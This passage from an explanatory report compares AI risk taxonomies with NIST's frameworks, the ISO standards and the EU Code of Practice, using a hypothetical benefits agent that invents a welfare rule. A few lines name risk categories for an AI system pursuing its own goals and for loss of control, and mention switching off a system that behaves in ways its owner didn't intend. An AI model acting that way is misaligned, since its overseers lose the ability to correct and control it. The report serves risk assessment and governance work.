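Suppose the office's sorters agree on 74 of 100 harms. If the taxonomy has two categories and each sorter puts 80 harms in the first, they would agree on 68 per cent by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and kappa is only 0.19. If it has ten categories and each sorter uses them equally often, chance agreement is 10 per cent and kappa is 0.71. The same rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of clear definitions in the first taxonomy and fairly good evidence in the second.

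Listing the disputes by pairs of categories also helps. If 15 of the 26 disputes are between "wrong refusal" and "delayed payment", adding one sentence to those definitions may settle most of them.

**Inspecting crowded categories.** A crowded category may contain harms that need their own category, as in the DeepMind example, or it may reflect what people currently report. According to MIT's incident tracker, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. The sorters can read 20 entries from the category and consider whether they need different remedies. At the welfare office, several might concern claimants who can't reach a person. Nearly 23,000 of the Reddit posts contain a similar complaint about AI platforms, so the problem could well deserve a subcategory.

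After revising the categories, the office needs to test them on new harms, because it changed them to fit the old ones. If the second sample contains about as many unplaced and disputed harms as the first, the revision probably solved only the particular cases that prompted it.

### Harms that no record contains

A harm enters a catalogue only if it has happened, someone has noticed it and connected it with AI, and someone has published it. Many harms go unrecorded as a result. For example, one entry in the AI Incident Database concerns hiring software that allegedly scored job applicants in secret. A rejected applicant who doesn't know about the score can't report it.

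Some harms are recorded years after they happen. The incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026 include an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, after police relied on facial recognition. The database has charts of its reporting delays and the publications its reports come from, which can help a taxonomy builder judge what a sample is likely to lack.

Changes in the totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. Booth reports that the AI Incident Database recorded more incidents in the ten months to October 2025 than in all of 2024. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Rowe and colleagues found that posts about harm increased over the 18 months they studied, but they had chosen communities based on posts from the final two months, which alone would produce some increase. These trends don't show whether a given use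 of AI is becoming more dangerous.

Other harms have never happened. No incident database can contain a case of AI causing human extinction, so a lack of recorded incidents is not evidence against including a category for catastrophic risks. Removing every empty category would limit the taxonomy to kinds of harm that have already occurred.

Sorting a known harm is also much easier than foreseeing it, as the grief over AI companions illustrates. A harder test would be to give assessors the taxonomy and a description of a product as it was before an incident, ask them to list possible harms, and check whether they included the one that followed. The assessors couldn't have heard of the incident beforehand, which rules out famous cases, but the databases contain plenty of obscure ones.

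## Comparing top-down taxonomies with the NIST framework and similar structures

Many organisations manage AI risk with a framework that organises the work but leaves them to identify the risks. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST started with a top-down taxonomy but later dropped it, for reasons that are useful to anyone building one.

### The taxonomy NIST drafted in 2021

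NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) is a short draft that divides sources of risk into three categories according to how people can assess them.

| Category | How people assess it | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Technical design attributes | Designers control these directly, and software can measure them | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, security and resilience |
| Socio-technical attributes | A person has to judge them | Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety, managing bias |
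| Guiding principles | A society's norms and laws set the standard | Fairness, accountability, transparency |

NIST began with three sets of principles, from the OECD, the EU and a US executive order on AI in the federal government. It wanted a simpler scheme to help people recognise and manage risks. For the benefits agent, the welfare office could measure the share of wrong refusals automatically and write a limit into the contract. It would have to ask claimants to find out whether they understand a refusal. Whether it is fair to refuse a claim because one form arrived late depends on law and custom, which experts would have to turn into a rule for the agent.

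The draft includes a crosswalk, a table matching its categories to the three sets of principles. The match is rough, and NIST had to split three of the EU's seven principles between categories. For example, it split "technical robustness and safety" by putting robustness under technical attributes and safety under socio-technical ones. An organisation converting its records from the EU's scheme to NIST's would have to reread every record filed under that principle.

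NIST also had trouble applying its own division. The draft first gives transparency as an example of the second category and privacy as an example of the third, but its detailed lists put them the other way round.

NIST acknowledged that the taxonomy "cannot be claimed to be collectively exhaustive", and expected new sources of risk to appear within the three categories. A more serious limitation is that all 12 entries are things people want from an AI system, so each risk is the lack of one of them. This makes it hard to classify harm from a system that works well. For example, a model can be accurate, reliable and easy to understand while it helps a fraudster write convincing letters to people who claim benefits. The closest entry is security, which in the draft also covers hostile uses of a model.

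### Why NIST dropped the split

Two months later, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) organised the planned framework around four functions, or kinds of work, and cited the taxonomy only in a footnote. NIST's first full draft, published in March 2022, brought back the three categories as classes of "characteristics" of trustworthy AI. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment*, the technical class still covered factors under designers' direct control, and the socio-technical class still required human judgement.

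Public comments on this draft were mixed. In its *Response to NIST on Draft Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework*, the Bipartisan Policy Center welcomed a common taxonomy because it would make risks easier to discuss, but asked for a clear definition of "harm" with examples. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that a focus on characteristics could obscure the specific risks a system does or doesn't pose. GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, proposed adding a socio-technical characteristic for misuse and abuse and a guiding principle on alignment with human values. Both additions would help with the fraudster's letters, which suggests that outsiders could see the gap.

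The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), came out that August. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) reports that it replaced the three classes with seven interrelated elements, none ranked above the others. NIST credited the feedback it had received. A likely reason for the change appears in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), where a group of researchers praised NIST for removing a "confusing" split and confirming that all the characteristics involve human judgement.

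The 2021 draft already partly acknowledged this point, noting that people must choose which technical measures to use and what values are acceptable. Software can measure how often the benefits agent wrongly refuses a claim, but a person must decide whether 1 in 100 is good enough. A category defined by how people measure something can also lose entries when someone invents a new measurement. NIST classed privacy as a matter of judgement, but Eticas now bases part of its privacy grade on automated tests of how often a model discloses email addresses.

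After NIST removed the split, two groups of computing researchers, CRA-Industry and the Computing Community Consortium, complained in their *Response to Request for Information (RFI) on the Second Draft* that NIST still presented several partly overlapping frameworks that looked forced together.

### What the 2023 framework offers instead

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) keeps the four functions and divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Almost all of these describe something an organisation should do or have in place.

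| Function | What the organisation does | Subcategories | Example at the welfare office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and lines of accountability | 19 | Names the executive responsible for the agent |
| Map | Establishes the context and identifies risks | 18 | Records who makes claims and what a wrong refusal costs them |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 22 | Measures wrong refusals in each of the 40 languages |
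| Manage | Sets priorities and responds to risks | 13 | Pauses refusals when the queue of appeals gets too long |

The framework also contains two short lists that look more like a taxonomy. One gives examples of harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. The other has seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST now describes all seven as socio-technical, but singles out validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness.

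Under "measure", the office has to evaluate the agent for each of these characteristics and for its environmental impact, which is not one of the seven. But the framework gives an assessor little help in working out what might go wrong at a welfare office. One "measure" subcategory refers to the risks "enumerated during the MAP function", while the main "map" subcategory on impacts covers the likelihood and magnitude of "each identified impact". NIST names some places to look for risks, such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders, but it doesn't provide a list of them. Two offices could therefore complete all 72 subcategories for the same agent and identify few of the same risks.

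A top-down taxonomy has almost the opposite strengths. Both offices would work through the same headings, but the taxonomy wouldn't specify who in either office should read the results.

### Twelve risks for generative AI

NIST expects users to adapt the framework by writing profiles. A use-case profile fits the framework to one setting, such as hiring. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many sectors share. An organisation can also write a "current" profile of how it manages AI risk now and a "target" profile of how it wants to manage it, then plan how to close the gaps.

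The Generative AI Profile, published as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is cross-sectoral and adds a list of 12 risks, whereas the main framework has no list of risks. NIST suggests one way to group them, adapted partly from an international scientific report on AI safety.

| Suggested group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Technical or model risks | Confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias or homogenisation; value chain and component integration; data privacy |
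| Misuse by humans | Information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; obscene, degrading or abusive content; data privacy |
| Ecosystem or societal risks | Environmental impacts; intellectual property; data privacy |

NIST wrote the list first and offered the groups in a footnote, so its framework is closer to a bottom-up catalogue with optional headings, and it has some of the usual problems. Data privacy is in all three groups. The misuse group includes "Human-AI configuration", which covers people relying on a system too much or becoming emotionally attached to it, and hardly anyone would call that misuse. NIST also names each risk after its outcome, its object or its source, so the list mixes harms with causes. For example, "Value chain and component integration" covers poorly checked parts from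 suppliers, which could lead to several of the other 11 risks.

NIST links each risk to the characteristics it threatens, but the links don't distinguish the risks very well. NIST links at least 9 of the 12 risks to "safe", and it links human-AI configuration to six of the seven characteristics.

NIST's list includes only risks for which there was evidence in July 2024, and deliberately excludes speculative risks from more advanced systems. None of its 12 risks is about an AI system pursuing its own goals, which has its own subdomain in the AI Risk Repository. Requiring evidence keeps a list manageable, but someone has to update it as new evidence arrives, which happens quickly in this field.

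### The framework's status in late 2026

In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a blog guide for company risk teams, reported in March that no version 1.1 had appeared and that the four functions were staying. NIST's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, states that version 1.0 "is being revised". No replacement seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so organisations are still using the text from January 2023.

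The instruction affects some parts of the framework much more than others. One of the six "govern" categories is about diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. The subcategory on environmental impact might also change, although it doesn't mention climate change. Misinformation is part of "information integrity" in the Generative AI Profile, but it isn't clear whether the instruction covers the profiles.

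The functions can stay the same through this sort of change because they include so little about particular risks. That makes the framework stable, but an organisation that takes its subjects from NIST could stop considering one of them without any visible gap in its process. The organisation would be safer keeping its own list of risks and comparing that list with each new version.

NIST is still developing new profiles. In April 2026, it released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure. It has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which builds on its older Cybersecurity Framework. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes two of the profile's focus areas, "Defend", which covers using AI to protect systems, and "Thwart", which covers protecting against attackers who use AI. An office using both frameworks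 might record a payslip forged with AI under "Thwart" in one and "information integrity" in the other.

NIST also develops taxonomies. In November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and ways to mitigate them, with a focus on AI agents. Comments are open until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. It includes an index so that other documents can refer precisely to a particular attack.

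This taxonomy covers a much narrower subject than the one from 2021, which probably makes it easier to maintain. Every attacker has goals and some knowledge, so the taxonomy can classify all attacks along those dimensions. AI risks as a whole have no comparable shared dimensions, because they also include accidents, pollution and bad policy.

The new draft uses "SI" where earlier ones used "AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that a September executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A search of NIST's publications for only "AI" could miss the draft, which is another reason to match entries by identifier rather than name.

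### The ISO standards and the EU Code of Practice

Two international standards take a similar approach to NIST's framework. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) is guidance that applies the general process of ISO 31000 to AI: establish the context, then identify, analyse, evaluate and treat the risks. Its annexes include a list of common objectives, such as fairness and privacy, and seven broad sources of risk:

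- complexity of the environment
- lack of transparency and explainability
- level of automation
- machine learning, including problems with data
- hardware
- the system's life cycle
- technology readiness

This is a small top-down taxonomy of sources, though it has only one main level and users don't have to adopt it.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI. The organisation must assess risks and, separately, the consequences for individuals and societies. It must also compare its safeguards with a list of 38 controls and justify leaving any out. Auditors can certify an organisation against this standard, which they can't do with guidance like ISO/IEC 23894. A certificate would show that the shop has a working process, but not that its chatbot protects addresses.

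The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to a risk taxonomy. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the EU market or society widely, and following the code is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that providers must always assess:

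- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also search for other risks. The code directs them to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists possible sources of risk to examine, including a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances. Capabilities and affordances are also top-level categories in PRA for AI, so an assessor could use some of the analysis for both.

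Combining a short compulsory list with a structured search is a sensible design. The list ensures that every provider considers the risks that worry regulators most, and the search gives providers a chance of finding risks that aren't on the list. But providers could put most of their effort into the four named risks, because those are the ones a regulator is certain to check.

### Following one false answer through each structure

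Suppose a student asks the benefits agent whether students can apply. The agent confidently replies that rule 14 excludes them, but there is no such rule. The student believes the agent and never makes a claim, so there is no refusal on record and nobody can appeal.

Confident false output is one of the most familiar problems with language models, so it should be easy to classify. The table shows where it would probably go.

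| Structure | Where the false answer fits | What the structure doesn't capture |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2021 draft | Accuracy, for the invented rule; explainability, for the student's mistaken trust | The two problems as a single risk |
| AI RMF 1.0 | Several tasks: document the agent's knowledge limits (MAP 2.2), estimate the impact (MAP 5.1), test validity and safety (MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6) | A heading for the risk |
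| Generative AI Profile | Confabulation | What the student loses |
| NIST's 2026 draft on attacks | Nowhere, unless an attacker caused it | Accidents |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Machine learning, or lack of transparency and explainability | A specific entry |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The assessment of consequences for individuals, if the assessor thinks of it | A specific entry |
| EU Code of Practice | Hallucination, listed as a propensity and therefore a possible source of systemic risk | Harm to one person, or to a few thousand |
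| PRA for AI | An incompetence hazard under "General knowledge structure", leading to "Economic & Opportunities" | A single heading for false statements made with confidence |

Only the Generative AI Profile has an entry for the failure itself, confabulation, which it defines as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. NIST attributes confabulation to how generative models work. A language model predicts likely words, which can produce false statements. NIST links the risk to four characteristics: valid and reliable, safe, explainable and interpretable, and fair. An assessor can use these links to find the relevant tests under "measure".

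Even here the categories overlap. If a caseworker copies the invented rule into a letter without checking it, the event also belongs under human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance. If the student posts the rule in a forum, the event falls under information integrity too. NIST's suggested groups make this worse because they place both of those risks under misuse, although nobody in this example misused anything. The office would do better to file the event once under confabulation and record the caseworker's mistake and the forum post as later steps in the pathway.

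AI RMF 1.0 has no place for the risk, but under MAP 2.2 the office would document what the agent doesn't know and how people will oversee its output. This step is useful, and the other structures mostly lack it. If the office did it properly, it might notice that nobody reviews answers to general questions, because caseworkers see only refusals that claimants appeal. An assessor using the category "confabulation" could easily test how often the agent invents rules and still miss that these inventions leave no trace.

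PRA for AI splits the event differently. The false rule is a failure of knowledge, but whether the student believes it depends partly on the agent's persuasiveness, which belongs under "Psychosocial Navigation". An assessor could connect the two by checking whether pairs of aspects interact, but may record a minor error and a harmless social skill if they review each aspect separately.

The names differ as well. NIST chose "confabulation" after some commenters objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human qualities to software. The EU code and IBM's Atlas use "hallucination", and the AI Risk Repository uses "false or misleading information".

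### Who decides which risks matter

Critics often say that process frameworks defer to the priorities of whoever builds or uses the AI, and the text of AI RMF 1.0 gives this some support. NIST does not prescribe risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation should be ready to bear. That tolerance also determines how much risk management the organisation does (GOVERN 1.3) and how far it consults outside experts and affected communities (MEASURE 1.3). A company that tolerates a lot of risk can therefore do fewer checks, which makes it less likely to discover that it tolerates too much risk.

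In 2022, UC Berkeley's researchers raised a related problem with NIST's second draft, which had narrowed two subcategories from all the risks an organisation had listed to "the most significant risks". They thought organisations should decide what to do about every risk they identify, since several lesser ones may be cheap to fix. NIST compromised in the final version. Organisations start by measuring the most significant risks and must document any risks they will not or cannot measure, but they still need to plan responses only for high-priority risks.

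The argument for letting organisations set their own risk thresholds is that NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and no single threshold would suit a hospital, a bank and a shop. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly supported this approach. Where laws or professional rules already set limits for a sector, NIST directs organisations to follow them. The framework also sets a minimum standard that development and deployment should stop if a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. Each organisation judges whether its own system has reached that point.

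This reply is a convincing reason not to set thresholds, but a much weaker reason not to name the risks, because an organisation can consider a named risk and still decide how much of it to accept. The EU code, for example, requires providers to assess the four named risks, but they define and justify their own criteria for what is acceptable. PRA for AI also supplies the categories and leaves the final decision to the organisation.

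A compulsory list has drawbacks too. A shop with five employees can't spend days on 61 aspects, and a list that suits every organisation may be too general to be useful. A reasonable compromise would be a short core of risks that everyone considers, with a longer list for organisations whose systems can do more damage. The 12 risks in NIST's profile could serve as the core for generative AI, although the profile is voluntary.

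In 2023 NIST left it to future work to establish whether organisations that follow the framework have safer AI systems, and it encouraged users to evaluate the framework for themselves. It also warned that using the framework would not by itself create the right incentives. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on launching the benefits agent by June can fill in every subcategory and still rate each risk as low.

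### Using a taxonomy in the "map" function

An organisation can use both kinds of structure. In NIST's concept paper, the purpose of "map" is to "find, recognize, and describe risks", and a taxonomy can help with much of that. The table shows what a taxonomy's categories might add to the welfare office's records.

| Map task | A typical entry without a taxonomy | What the categories could add |
|---|---|---|
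| Document uses, users and possible impacts (MAP 1.1) | "Claimants get faster decisions" | Under economic impacts: a short delay can cost someone with no savings their home |
| Document knowledge limits and oversight (MAP 2.2) | "The agent may make mistakes" | Under confabulation: it invents rules, and nobody reviews general answers |
| Map the risks of components from suppliers (MAP 4.1) | The name of the model's supplier | Under value chain: a supplier's update could change the agent's answers overnight |
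| Estimate the likelihood and size of each impact (MAP 5.1) | "Medium" | A specific scenario that the office can estimate |

For the last task, the office could estimate the harm from the invented rule. Suppose the agent invents a rule in 3 of 300 test answers, or 1 per cent. At 2,000 questions a day, that would be about 20 false answers. If 1 in 10 of them causes someone with a valid claim to give up, 2 claimants a day lose out, or 500 in a year of 250 working days. At $3,000 each, their losses total $1.5 million. These figures are all hypothetical, and the 1 in 10 is the weakest because people who give up never come back to complain. Still, the office can use the estimate to decide what to find out next, which it couldn't do with a rating of "medium".

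The office then uses the result in the other functions. Under "measure", it can choose a test for invented rules and record that it has no good way to count people who gave up. Under "manage", it might have the agent link every answer to the published rule, so that a claimant or caseworker can check the answer. The office documents any remaining risk for the people who use the agent (MANAGE 1.4).

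The choice of taxonomy depends on the system. For a chatbot that only answers questions, NIST's 12 risks are a convenient starting point because they are already linked to the framework. The benefits agent also makes payments and pursues targets, so its assessors would need categories for what it can do as well as what it can say, such as the capabilities and affordances in PRA for AI. A company that wants more detail on content and legal compliance could draw entries from a long catalogue such as AIR 2024. In each case, someone has to record which framework subcategory each entry supports, or the taxonomy is likely to go unused after the first assessment.

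A taxonomy can't supply most of what belongs under "govern". It may help an assessor discover that the agent invents rules, but it doesn't assign anyone to fix this, give anyone the authority to switch the agent off, or provide a plan for paying claimants while it is off. NIST's framework has subcategories for assigning responsibilities (GOVERN 2.1) and for deactivating a system that behaves in ways its owner didn't intend (MANAGE 2.4). The office should complete both before the launch. Otherwise, it might not learn that only the supplier can turn the agent off until several thousand appeals have built up.
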